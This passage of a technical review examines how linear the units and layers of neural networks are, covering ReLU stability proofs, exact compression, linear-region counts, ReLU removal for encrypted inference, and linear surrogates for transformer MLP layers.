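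The trained networks were not perfectly linear. With 8,000 examples, the training loss settled at about 0.082, below the noise variance of 0.09. A few units had failed to align and later grew to fit individual examples. When Boursier and Flammarion continued training with ever smaller steps, the loss fell only to about 0.0815, so large steps were not what kept the network from fitting the noise.

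Measuring the linear share of each unit would not reveal this convergence. On centred normal inputs, a ReLU unit without a bias has a centred pre-activation whatever its weights, so its linear share is 73% both before and after training. In this experiment, training produced an almost linear network without changing the linear share of any of its 10,000 units. A group of units can be linear even if none of its members is, and a survey that measures one unit at a time will miss such a group.

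Boursier and Flammarion also trained the network on a nonlinear target, an average of five ReLU units, which helps to separate the effect of the task from that of the optimiser. With enough examples, the network again ignored most of the noise and its test loss came close to the noise variance, so it had learned the nonlinear target. The network in the original experiment was therefore linear because its target was linear.

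*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes the opposite case, in which no linear function fits all the data but a network of two units can. A much wider network that starts from small enough weights still ends up close to ReLU(β·x), where β is now the least-squares fit, and training doesn't improve it further. The optimiser and the small initial weights produce this near-linear solution.

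### Few linear pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions in which no unit switches on or off, and within each region the network is exactly linear. With one input and one output, a network with K layers of N units can have on the order of N^K regions. Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016) state in *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks* that after standard random initialisation and a few training steps, the number is only on the order of NK, which they prove in a companion paper. For four layers of 64 units, N^K is about 17 million and NK is 256.

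The gap arises because each unit adds a new piece only where its pre-activation crosses zero. To reach N^K, every layer would have to fold the input line back and forth so that pre-activations in the next layer cross zero many times. Random weights rarely produce such folds, so a typical unit's pre-activation crosses zero only a few times.

Some units never cross zero on the data. Chen and colleagues built a network with three inputs and 20 hidden layers of 64 units and trained it for five steps on 1,000 points of random noise. On average, 5% of the units in the third layer output zero for every data point, as did 20% in the tenth layer and 30% in the twentieth. These stable units are always off. Chen and colleagues don't report how many units are always on, but there should be about as many, because random weights are as likely to be positive as negative. If so, more than half of the twentieth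 layer was linear on the data almost from the start, before the network could have learned much.

The evidence that training preserves this simplicity is less direct. For networks with several inputs, Chen and colleagues measured how much random noise a network could fit rather than counting its pieces. Their measure was the sum of the network's squared outputs on the training points. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers reached at most about 370, 580 and 600 after 50,000 passes through the data. A perfect fit to the largest dataset would have given about 2,500, and all three networks had more than enough parameters to achieve it. The result depended on how the data was divided into batches, so it reflects the training procedure as much as the network.

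Another experiment suggests why training adds pieces slowly. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 64 points from a line with a few bends, plus noise. The networks fitted the bent line first. They fitted the noise much later, at about the same rate as networks trained only on the noise. Rapidly varying functions need many pieces and take longer to learn.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found few linear regions both at initialisation and throughout training. Fan and colleagues studied the shapes of these regions. Each face of a region is where some unit switches on or off, so a region can have as many faces as the network has units. They call a region simple if it has fewer than half that number. They constructed networks with complicated regions to show that these are possible, but found mostly simple regions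 in ordinary networks before and after training.

A small number of linear pieces is weak evidence that individual units are linear. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of N units has at most N + 1 pieces, yet every unit can have its kink in the middle of the data. The counts show that stacking layers rarely multiplies the number of bends. Determining whether a unit is linear still requires checking where its kink lies relative to the data.

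### Finding the cause

A linear fit to a trained network can't establish whether the task, the data or the optimiser produced the linear behaviour, but retraining under changed conditions can help. Larger initial weights move smooth units out of the range where they are nearly linear, and weaken the early alignment of ReLU units. Asymmetric inputs, or a target with an even part, remove the conditions for exact cancellation. Training on a target known to be nonlinear tests whether the network stays linear even when the task requires a nonlinear function. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, ReLU networks still matched linear networks in some respects when the initial weights were large, so small initial weights were not the only cause of the match in those simulations.

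## Which units in a ReLU network are exactly linear, and how many can be made so?

Whether a ReLU unit is stable, and therefore exactly linear, depends on which inputs are possible. If inputs could take any value, every first-layer unit with a non-zero weight would be on for some and off for others. But real inputs have limits, such as those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A unit is stable if its pre-activation keeps the same sign for every possible image within these limits, so a proof of stability also covers images that appear in no dataset.

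### Proving that a unit is stable

The cheapest proof uses interval bounds. Suppose each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. The pre-activation is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its minimum and every input with a negative weight is at its maximum:

lowest z = b + (sum of w_j l_j over positive w_j) + (sum of w_j u_j over negative w_j).

Swapping l_j and u_j gives the highest value. If the lowest value is above zero, the unit is always on, and if the highest is below zero, it is always off. Applying the ReLU to both values gives the range of the unit's output, which becomes an input range for the next layer.

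These bounds are exact in the first layer, because each pixel can vary independently of the others, but they are often too wide in later layers. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let two first-layer units compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Each output ranges from 0 to 1, so a second-layer unit with pre-activation z = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 has interval bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, which would allow it to switch on. But h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, and their sum is |x|, so z never exceeds −0.5 and the unit is always off.

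Mixed-integer linear programming takes such dependencies into account. It finds the maximum or minimum of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and a variable k for the size of the negative part:

z = h − k, with 0 ≤ h ≤ M·a and 0 ≤ k ≤ K·(1 − a).

M and K are constant upper bounds on h and k, and interval arithmetic can supply them. If a = 1, k must be 0 and h equals z. If a = 0, h must be 0 and z equals −k, which cannot be positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a solver can find the largest and smallest pre-activation of any later unit over all possible inputs.

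The computation can take a very long time, since N units have up to 2^N on–off patterns. Allowing a to take fractional values gives an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve, and its bounds are still valid but can be looser. The solver can also stop early, as *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) points out. A negative upper bound on z already proves that a unit is always off, and a single input with positive z disproves it.

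### Folding an always-on unit into the next layer

An always-off unit outputs zero, so one can simply delete it. An always-on unit takes more work. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

A unit in the next layer computes y = ReLU(2h₁ − 3h₂ + 4h₃ − 1). The three pre-activations range from 0.5 to 2.5, from −1 to 1 and from −2.5 to −0.5. So h₁ is always on, h₃ is always off, and only h₂ has its kink inside the domain. Deleting h₃ and writing x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 in place of h₁ gives

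y = ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − 3h₂ − 1) = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3h₂).

For example, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the original units output 2, 0 and 0, so y = 4 − 1 = 3. The folded version also gives 1 + 2 = 3. The two networks agree everywhere in the domain but can differ outside it.

The folded unit takes x₁ and x₂ directly as inputs, so the network needs shortcut connections that skip a layer. These can add more parameters than folding removes. According to *Linearity-based neural network compression*, folding m units removes m(p + q + 1) parameters and adds pq, where p and q are the numbers of units in the layers before and after. With 100 units in each layer, folding makes the network smaller only if at least 50 units are linear.

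Serra and colleagues avoid shortcuts by merging always-on units. If the layer above had a fourth unit h₄ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1), it would also always be on, and h₄ would equal 2h₁ − 0.9 throughout the domain. One could then delete h₄ and adjust the next layer's bias and its weight on h₁. Merging requires the weights of one always-on unit to be a linear combination of the weights of others. If all the units in a layer are always on, the layer is a linear map and one can fold it into the next layer.

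### How many units pass the test

In their 2020 experiments, Serra and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, 31 for each combination of width and L1 regularisation. L1 regularisation adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table gives averages, with both hidden layers combined.

| Units per layer | L1 weight | Accuracy | Always off | Always on | Still nonlinear |
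|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 96.68% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 4.2 | 1.0 | 44.8 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 10.8 | 9.9 | 29.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 97.62% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 15.1 | 11.5 | 73.4 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% | 29.4 | 39.9 | 30.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 | 141.2 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

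Without the penalty, none of the 93 networks had any stable units. A mild penalty improved accuracy and made between 10% and 29% of the units stable. A penalty five times as strong made between 41% and 78% of them stable, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with no penalty.

Accuracy seems to follow the number of nonlinear units more closely than the total number of units. Networks with about 45 nonlinear units reached 97.2% at width 25 and 97.1% at width 100, and those with about 30 reached 95.8% at width 25 and 96.1% at width 50. But the penalty's strength also differs between these networks, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of having fewer nonlinear units.

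The penalty creates stable units by making each unit's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias, so that the sign of the bias determines whether the unit is on. An always-on unit with tiny weights is exactly linear, but its output may also be close to constant, so stability is weaker evidence that the network learned a simple structure.

All the compression came from always-off units. At width 100 with the strong penalty, the networks had 93 always-on units on average, and the algorithm merged none of them. This isn't surprising in the first layer, where about 36 always-on units had 784 input weights each. Vectors with so many entries are unlikely to be linear combinations of one another.

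The zeros in the table seem surprising given the many always-off units that Chen and colleagues found in an almost untrained network. Their network had 20 hidden layers rather than two, but the standard of evidence also differs. Suppose a first-layer unit has 784 random weights with standard deviation σ. A proof that the unit is always off has to cover the image that is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere, which raises the pre-activation by about 313σ. For an image unrelated to the weights, the weighted sum is typically no larger than 28σ. With a bias of −150σ, the unit would be off for practically every image anyone would show it, but it would fail the test because the first image would turn it on.

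The 2020 method examined units one at a time, which limited it to small networks. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced the separate problems with a single one. Two inputs are enough to disprove a unit's stability, one that turns it on and one that turns it off, so they first ran the training set through the network and ruled out every unit that switched. The solver then searched for inputs that put the remaining units into a state not yet seen. Once it had proved that no such input existed, the units that still remained were known to be stable. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the median speedup over the older method was 183 times, and the new method handled networks with five layers of 100 units or two of 800.

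In the larger networks too, exact compression removed almost nothing without L1 regularisation. With an L1 penalty that did not reduce accuracy, it removed about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it has any effect. Some of the removed connections had such large weights that the usual method of pruning the smallest weights first would have kept them until 99% of connections were gone.

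Serra and colleagues also tried treating units as stable without proof if they were always active or always inactive on the training set. This selected 32% of the units on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Only about 1% of the selected units left that state on the test set. Stability on the training set is therefore a good guide to new data of the same type, but it gives no guarantee for unusual inputs.

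### Units that are on most of the time

*Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) started from the rule that a ReLU unit after the first layer is linear if its weights and bias are all non-negative. The rule takes little computation to check and is equivalent to an interval bound with a lower limit of zero on each input and no upper limit. In 61 networks trained on different classification tasks, only 18 units had non-negative weights and biases. All 18 were in the first layer, where inputs can be negative, so the rule did not prove any unit linear.

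The method therefore relies on the activation rate, the fraction of sample inputs for which a unit is on. It replaces units whose rate is above a chosen threshold with shortcut connections that carry z. Lowering the threshold shrinks the network further. Most of the 61 networks kept their accuracy at a quarter of their original size, while a few lost as much as 50 percentage points. The 2025 paper calls the successful cases "lossless" because their accuracy didn't fall, but their function may have changed, which can't happen with the exact methods.

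The difference matters at low thresholds. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the loss stayed flat until the threshold fell to about 60%. If a unit's pre-activation z is normally distributed and positive 60% of the time, replacing ReLU(z) with z produces a mean squared error equal to 73% of the variance of the unit's output, so the unit is far from linear in the sense the replacement assumes. A more likely reason for the flat loss is that the network's predictions hardly depend on what the unit does when z is negative.

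Researchers can also alter a unit to make it stable. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) do this to speed up planning problems in chemical engineering, where small ReLU networks replace slow simulations. A solver has to consider both states of every unstable unit, so making a unit stable can save time.

The method looks for units that are in the same state for at least 90% of sampled inputs. It shifts each unit's bias just far enough to remove the exceptions, unless the shift would exceed 30% of the range of the unit's pre-activations. It then corrects the next layer's biases for the average error. Units that are now always off disappear, and the solver treats those that are now always on as linear. A separate step merges units whose outputs are nearly proportional.

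On a two-dimensional test function, the changes cut the average solving time from 147 to 49 seconds, while the networks' R² on test data fell from 0.9997 to 0.9875. In a model of aviation fuel production with three networks, solving times fell by 40% to 50%, but two instances of the problem no longer had a solution. Small errors that hardly affect an average score can still violate a hard constraint, and Plate and colleagues think the altered networks slightly overestimated the proportions of the products, which then added up to more than one.

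### Linear regions are a poor measure of nonlinearity

The networks in the previous example are "region-reduced" because stabilising and merging units lowers the number of linear regions the network divides its input space into. On the test function, the number fell by 16%, from about 6,700 to 5,700. But the region count alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to analyse. Networks trained with L1 regularisation had more regions, about 8,600, yet the solver needed only 10 seconds for them.

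The number of linear regions is also an unreliable measure of how nonlinear a network is, because it ignores how much the slope changes from one region to the next. On the interval from −1 to 1, |x| has only two regions, but it departs from the straight line between its endpoints by as much as 1. A function on the same interval with 100 regions of equal width, whose slopes alternate between 1.00 and 1.01, stays within 0.0001 of the line between its endpoints.

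In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) found that the number of linear regions in trained image classifiers was only weakly related to how nonlinear the output was. They counted the regions along paths through slightly shifted copies of a training image. They also measured absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along each straight segment of a path and a straight line joining the output's values at the segment's ends. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.15 and 0.27, depending on the network and the training data.

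Randomly changing some training labels forces a network to learn a more irregular function. When Gamba and colleagues did this to 20% of the labels, absolute deviation rose on practically every path in both types of network they tested, ResNet18 and VGG8. The region count rose on most paths in ResNet18 but on practically none in VGG8.

The number of regions and absolute deviation also changed differently with width. In a ResNet18 trained on partly wrong labels, the number of regions kept growing as the network was widened, but absolute deviation peaked at the width where the network first fitted all its training labels, then fell along with the test error. Beyond that width, neighbouring regions had more similar slopes.

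Multiplying a network's outputs by ten also multiplies its absolute deviation by ten, so some of the increase under wrong labels could come from larger outputs rather than more curvature. Even so, the region count doesn't show whether a network is nearly linear. Chen and colleagues found low counts in lightly trained networks, but a network with few regions can still be far from linear, and one with many can be close to it.

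### Removing ReLUs and retraining

Much larger networks can lose many of their ReLUs if the remaining weights can change. The main motive for this work has been encrypted inference, in which a company runs its model on a customer's data without either side revealing its model or data to the other. Cryptographic methods handle linear operations with almost no overhead, but each ReLU needs a slow protocol. Cho, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference*, measured 0.021 seconds per thousand ReLUs, so a network with 50,000 ReLUs spends about a second on them per image.

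Their method replaces every ReLU with a mixture,

c·ReLU(z) + (1 − c)·z,

where c starts at 1. Training then adjusts the weights and all the values of c together, with a penalty on the sum of the c values that grows whenever the number of ReLUs stops falling. Once few enough values of c remain above 0.01, the method sets those to 1 and the rest to 0. A further 100 passes through the data adapt the weights to the new network, partly by training it to imitate the outputs of the original one.

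Earlier methods made whole layers linear, or replaced ReLUs with polynomials one channel at a time. A channel is the output of one filter at all positions in the image. Cho and colleagues could remove ReLUs from whole channels or from single positions within a channel. With 50,000 ReLUs left, their networks were up to 4.25% more accurate than the best earlier ones. At 70% accuracy, encrypted inference took less than half as long. Since ReLUs account for most of the running time, this implies that the networks had roughly half as many.

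The method removed a much larger share of ReLUs from early layers than from later ones. Cho and colleagues offer a partial explanation with a theorem that making units linear reduces the number of examples a three-layer network can memorise. When the second layer is narrower than the first, the network keeps this capacity only if fewer of the second layer's units become linear.

*Layer Folding* (2021) gradually removed the activation functions from whole layers so that those layers could be merged with their neighbours. It tested fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and standard image classifiers with up to 56. For a given task, networks of different starting depths could be reduced to a similar depth before removing more layers substantially hurt accuracy. The paper calls this depth the effective degree of nonlinearity, and suggests that it may be greater for a task with 100 classes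 than for one with 10 because the 100-class task is more complex.

If a network recovers its accuracy after losing half its ReLUs, the task doesn't require them, but the original units need not have been linear. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) fits the target y = x exactly, although neither unit is close to linear on inputs centred on zero. Removing both ReLUs changes the output to x − (−x) = 2x, twice the target. Retraining can correct this by halving the output weights, which leaves a network that fits the target exactly with no nonlinear units.

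The same can happen in a large network whenever retraining moves a computation to other units or finds another solution to the task. Testing the original units requires replacing them while holding all other weights fixed, as researchers usually do when they fit linear surrogates to transformer layers. In the small network, this test would reveal the factor-of-two error. Before any retraining, one could also find the error by recording how often each pre-activation changes sign, which takes only one pass through the data.

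## How much of what a language model's MLP layers do is linear?

The proofs for ReLU units don't apply to the smooth and gated units of most language models, so researchers fit linear maps to recorded inputs and outputs instead. An early measurement of this kind made transformers look almost completely linear, largely because it included a signal that the layers pass on unchanged.

### A score of 0.99 between successive layers

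Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each transformer block, which consists of an attention step and an MLP layer. Their models included GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Let X hold the vectors that enter a block, one row per token, and Y the vectors that leave it, both centred and scaled so that their squared entries sum to 1. The linearity score is

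score = 1 − (smallest value of ‖XA − Y‖² over all matrices A),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This equals the linear share of the vector that leaves the block, except that the formula fits and scores the map on the same data. The scores were close to 1 in every model, with a headline value of 0.99.

But the vector that leaves a block is x + g(x), where x is the vector that entered and g(x) is what the block added. A linear map can copy x exactly, so all the error comes from g:

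1 − score = (1 − s) × Var(g) / Var(x + g),

where s is the linear share of g alone. If the addition has 1% of the output's variance, the score is at least 0.99 even when s is zero.

For example, suppose the stream has one coordinate x, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the block adds 0.1|x|, a V-shaped function with no linear part. The added term has variance 0.0036, the sum has variance 1.0036, and the score is 0.996. If the block instead added |x|, which has the same shape but is ten times as large, the output would be 2·ReLU(x) and the score would be 0.73.

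Razzhigaev and colleagues checked for this effect by subtracting each block's input from its output. The scores fell substantially, and they found that the blocks' additions were small compared with the stream. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) use this confound by fitting linear maps between layers to separate features that the stream carries forward from features that later layers compute.

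Even without the residual connection, an approximation that explains 99% of the variance could still make the model's predictions much worse. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream account for 90% of its variance after block 3. Keeping only the top 64 directions in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 524.

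Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured how linearity changed during training. The score with the residual included fell on average during pretraining, which could mean that the blocks' additions became less linear or just larger. The fine-tuning results are easier to interpret because they exclude the residual. The score rose in all seven models on all four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.38.

In another experiment, they trained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of successive layers towards the same direction. The blocks' contributions became less linear, and the larger model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The penalty may have raised the score for other reasons, but a model with more linear blocks is evidently not always better.

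### Replacing one MLP layer at a time

Balogh measured MLP layers separately from attention in six models from the GPT-2 family and Pythia, a family built for research. For each layer, he fitted a linear surrogate on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text using ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. He then measured how much worse the model performed on other Wikipedia text when the surrogate replaced the layer. Layer numbers here start at 0, as in his paper.

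| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest to replace | Most expensive to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M parameters) | 1–23 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | all 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
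| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity. The corresponding increases in loss range from 0.004 for layer 5 of GPT-2 Large to 1.8 for layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with less than a 4% increase in perplexity, but his figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support this.

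Part of the drop in performance may come from fitting the surrogates on too little text. With d input coordinates and n tokens, least squares typically increases the error on new text by a fraction of about d/(n − d), if the part a linear map can't explain behaves like noise. For 10,000 tokens, this is 11% in GPT-2 Medium and 34% in Pythia-2.8B, so the largest model's surrogates were probably the furthest from the best possible linear maps. The median drop in the Pythia family still shrank as the models grew. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports a similar trend from GPT-2 to GPT-2 Large, but its linear surrogates describe how a state passes through the later layers in one particular context.

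Whipp's survey of smaller models partly replicates Balogh's results. In Pythia-160M, replacing layer 2 raised perplexity by 56 points in Whipp's test and by 117.9%, or about 53 points, in Balogh's. Their results differ for layer 0, where Whipp found an increase of 52 points and Balogh found one of 16.9%, or about 8 points. Both used Wikipedia text, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Whipp also found that replacing layer 1, which Balogh didn't test, raised perplexity the most of the three, by 63 points.

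Balogh suggests that GPT-2's layers are easier to replace because its MLP layers run after attention, while Pythia runs the two in parallel. He also mentions that the models encode token positions differently. But the families differ in training data too. Llama-160m is also a counterexample to the first explanation. It runs attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, yet replacing layers 0, 1 and 3 raised its perplexity by 76, 19 and 40 points respectively in Whipp's survey.

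### Cheap to replace or close to linear?

As the TinyLlama-1.1B layers showed, being able to replace a layer's MLP with a linear surrogate at little loss in performance doesn't necessarily mean the layer is nearly linear. The surrogate replaces only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and if that addition is small, even a poor approximation does little harm. The residual connection can therefore make a layer look linear in this test too. Whipp found linear shares between 0.22 and 0.40 in layers 5 to 9 of the smallest GPT-2. These are in the middle of the network, and Balogh found that replacing the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium did little harm.

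Deleting the layer, or replacing its output with a constant, would separate the two possibilities. If a linear replacement raises perplexity much less than deletion does, it must carry information about the input. Balogh lists the lack of a comparison with pruning among the limitations of his study. Salfati makes one such comparison for the last block of Mistral 7B, a model with gated units. Skipping the block's MLP layer raised perplexity by 3.05, and replacing the layer's output with its average raised it by 4.51. Replacing the whole block, including attention, with a linear map raised it by only 1.71, so the linear map for this block does carry useful information about the input.

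Balogh argues that performance drops little partly because GELU is nearly straight over much of its range and small deviations average out over thousands of units. Both explanations apply equally to untrained layers, since a centred GELU unit with random weights already has a linear share of at least about 70%. GELU cannot explain the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia, because both use it. Balogh also cites the good performance of bilinear layers as support, although these layers are quadratic.

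He doesn't measure single units, so his results leave open how many of a layer's units are linear.

### A few tokens account for most of the cost

In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh measured how much the loss at each token rose when the surrogate replaced the MLP. The median increase was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. The 5% of tokens with the largest increases therefore add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average loss. Replacing a layer in this part of the model raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, which means the average loss rises by 0.016 to 0.025. The top 5% of tokens can thus account for nearly all of this increase in average loss, and on the other 95% the surrogate does about as well as the MLP on average.

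Balogh concludes that most MLP computations are nearly linear. But δ measures the effect on one prediction, so it's also close to zero when the MLP's output barely affects the next-token prediction. Its median can also be near zero even when there are gains and losses of similar size. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a comparable skew in the linear map's errors, which had a long tail in some layers of OPT-1.3B. They suggested that rare features on a few tokens might trigger strongly nonlinear processing.

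Balogh exploited the skew by training a gate for each layer, a small classifier that reads the MLP's input and sends each position to either the surrogate or the full MLP. The simplest gate is a logistic regression with d + 1 parameters, and larger gates rarely did much better. In GPT-2 models, gates sent 25% to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

These percentages don't estimate how many computations are linear. For training, Balogh normally labelled a position as safe for the surrogate if its δ was at or below the median, so about half were safe by definition. The gate also predicts these labels poorly. Given a random safe position and a random unsafe one, it ranks them correctly 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

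Random routing would come close to the same result. If replacing a layer at every position raises perplexity by 2%, using the surrogate at a random 40% of positions should raise it by roughly 0.8%. The small increase is therefore due more to the layer than to how the gate chooses positions. Balogh also estimates that gates in all 23 layers would reduce the model's computation by about 21%, but he gives no perplexity for that combination.

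### The function-word explanation

In GPT-2 Medium, the direction that each gate used to sort positions correlated with whether the token was a function word, such as "the" or "of", with absolute correlations from 0.18 to 0.62. This initially suggested that function words need nonlinear processing and content words don't.

Balogh then tested and rejected this idea. Across 50,000 tokens, a regression on 13 properties, including word frequency and part of speech, explained 0.2% to 1.3% of the variance in δ. The correlation between δ and function-word status was 0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23.

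He also tested whether the surrogate does worse than the MLP on the same tokens in new text. In layer 12, 221 tokens had an average δ above 0.05 in one part of the Wikipedia collection. Of these, 149 occurred in the sample from another part, where only 47 still exceeded the threshold and 40 had a negative average, meaning that the surrogate did better than the MLP. He found 100 of the 221 in LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, and 22 of those stayed above the threshold. The correlation between a token's average δ in the original text and in the new text was 0.04 for Wikipedia and −0.06 for LAMBADA.

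These results rule out using a fixed list of tokens to predict where the nonlinearity matters, but they don't show that token identity is irrelevant. A token needed only ten occurrences to enter the list, and δ is so skewed that one or two extreme values can determine an average over ten. Many tokens would drop off the list on new text for that reason alone.

Balogh argues that context determines where the MLP is needed, because a gate given only what earlier layers added to the token's embedding does as well as the full gate. In layer 12, this context gate ranks pairs correctly 57.5% of the time, against 57.9% for the full gate. However, a gate given only the token's embedding reaches 56.8%, and one that he lists as using "token type" matches the full gate. In layer 23, context has a clearer advantage over the embedding, at 60.5% against 56.7%, but the token-type gate reaches 60.7%.

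Balogh also looked for regions of the residual stream where the surrogate is always good enough. He sorted 15,000 positions into 20 clusters in each of three layers, and every cluster contained some positions where the surrogate worked well and some where it did poorly. So far, the only firm conclusion is that the positions where it does poorly are rare and hard to predict.

### Were some nonlinear layers harmful?

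Balogh's strongest claim is that the nonlinear MLP layers in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". One piece of evidence is that adding a gate slightly lowered the model's perplexity in 4 of 23 layers, by at most 0.10%, or 0.001 in loss. When one token in twenty has a δ above 0.45, an average over the 12,000 test tokens also has a sampling error of about 0.001. He also reports the best of four gate designs for each layer, which favours small improvements that arise by chance.

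The larger improvements come from experiments that also trained the rest of the model. Balogh replaced layers one at a time, starting from the middle, and fine-tuned the remaining weights for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity fell from 27.17 to 24.65 with two layers replaced, returned to 27.17 with five, and reached 46.71 with twelve. He describes the first five replacements as free, but the original model was not fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so we can't tell from this comparison how much training helped and how much replacement hurt.

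A longer experiment on layers 10 to 13 included the missing control, an ordinarily fine-tuned model that kept all its MLP layers. The perplexities marked with an asterisk are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Wikipedia perplexity | Change | Change on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.98 | | |
| Four linear layers, no fine-tuning | 27.09 | +17.9% | +36.7% |
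| Four linear layers, 2,000 steps | 20.64 | −10.2% | +38.6% |
| Four linear layers, continued training | 19.88* | −13.5% | not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no replacement | 19.58* | −14.8% | not reported |
| Four gated layers | 19.00 | −17.3% | +19.7% |

The fully linear version did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. If the nonlinearity in these layers had been harmful, the linear version should have done better. The comparison suggests that four of the 24 MLP layers can be made linear while raising perplexity by about 1.5%, at least on Wikipedia text and after retraining.

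The gated version beat the control by about 3%, but it kept the nonlinear MLPs. Its output in each of the four layers is a mixture,

g(x) × MLP(x) + (1 − g(x)) × (Wx + b),

with an average g of 0.356. The gates added 262,000 parameters, and because g depends on x, multiplying it by a linear map gives another nonlinear function. The improvement could therefore come from the extra flexibility of the mixture. Giving the control model a similar number of extra parameters would help to test this.

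LAMBADA perplexity rose in every version for which Balogh reports it. He attributes this to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but the four-layer model's LAMBADA perplexity had already risen 36.7% before fine-tuning, twice the increase on Wikipedia. The surrogates, which he fitted to Wikipedia text, seem to transfer badly to fiction. Fine-tuning may have caused some of the later increase, and a LAMBADA result for the control would show how much.

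Whipp ran a similar control on the smallest GPT-2, but fine-tuned only the layer under test. After 200 steps, the model with a linear surrogate in layer 1 had a perplexity of 57.3, compared with 64.3 for the original model before fine-tuning. The same training applied to the original MLP layer lowered perplexity to 43.6. In layer 10, the surrogate reached 66.3 and the original layer 43.9. A surrogate has less room to adapt because it has an eighth of the layer's parameters, but the experiment provides no evidence that the original layers were harmful.

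Training from scratch shows how well a model can do without ever having nonlinear MLP layers. In *AERO*, Jha and Reagen (2024) trained versions of the smallest GPT-2 on computer code. Making every MLP layer linear while keeping the normalisation steps and the usual attention raised perplexity by 25.6%, from about 2.7 to 3.4. Replacing GELU with ReLU raised it by only 2.5%. Attention and normalisation are still nonlinear, but they don't fully make up for the missing nonlinearity in the MLP layers.

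### Newer models with gated units

Balogh's paper is a single-author preprint, and all six of its models use GELU. The evidence on larger models with gated units comes mostly from studies of whole blocks, which makes the MLP's contribution harder to isolate.

Salfati fitted linear maps to what each block of Mistral 7B adds to the residual stream. The share explained rose from 0.17 in block 0 to 0.45 in block 5, 0.58 in block 15, 0.64 in block 25 and 0.93 in block 31, the last block. He interprets this as early blocks building features and late blocks refining them. But a map applied to one position at a time can't reproduce what attention brings in from other positions, so a low share in an early block may come from attention rather than from a strongly nonlinear MLP.

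Salfati reports a linear share of about 0.95 for every block of GPT-2, which seems to conflict with Whipp's much lower values for some of its MLP layers. Salfati's method can explain much of this difference. It fits only the output directions that hold 95% of the variance, so a score near 0.95 is close to the highest possible. It also divides the error by the total size of the output without subtracting the mean, so a constant output counts as linear.

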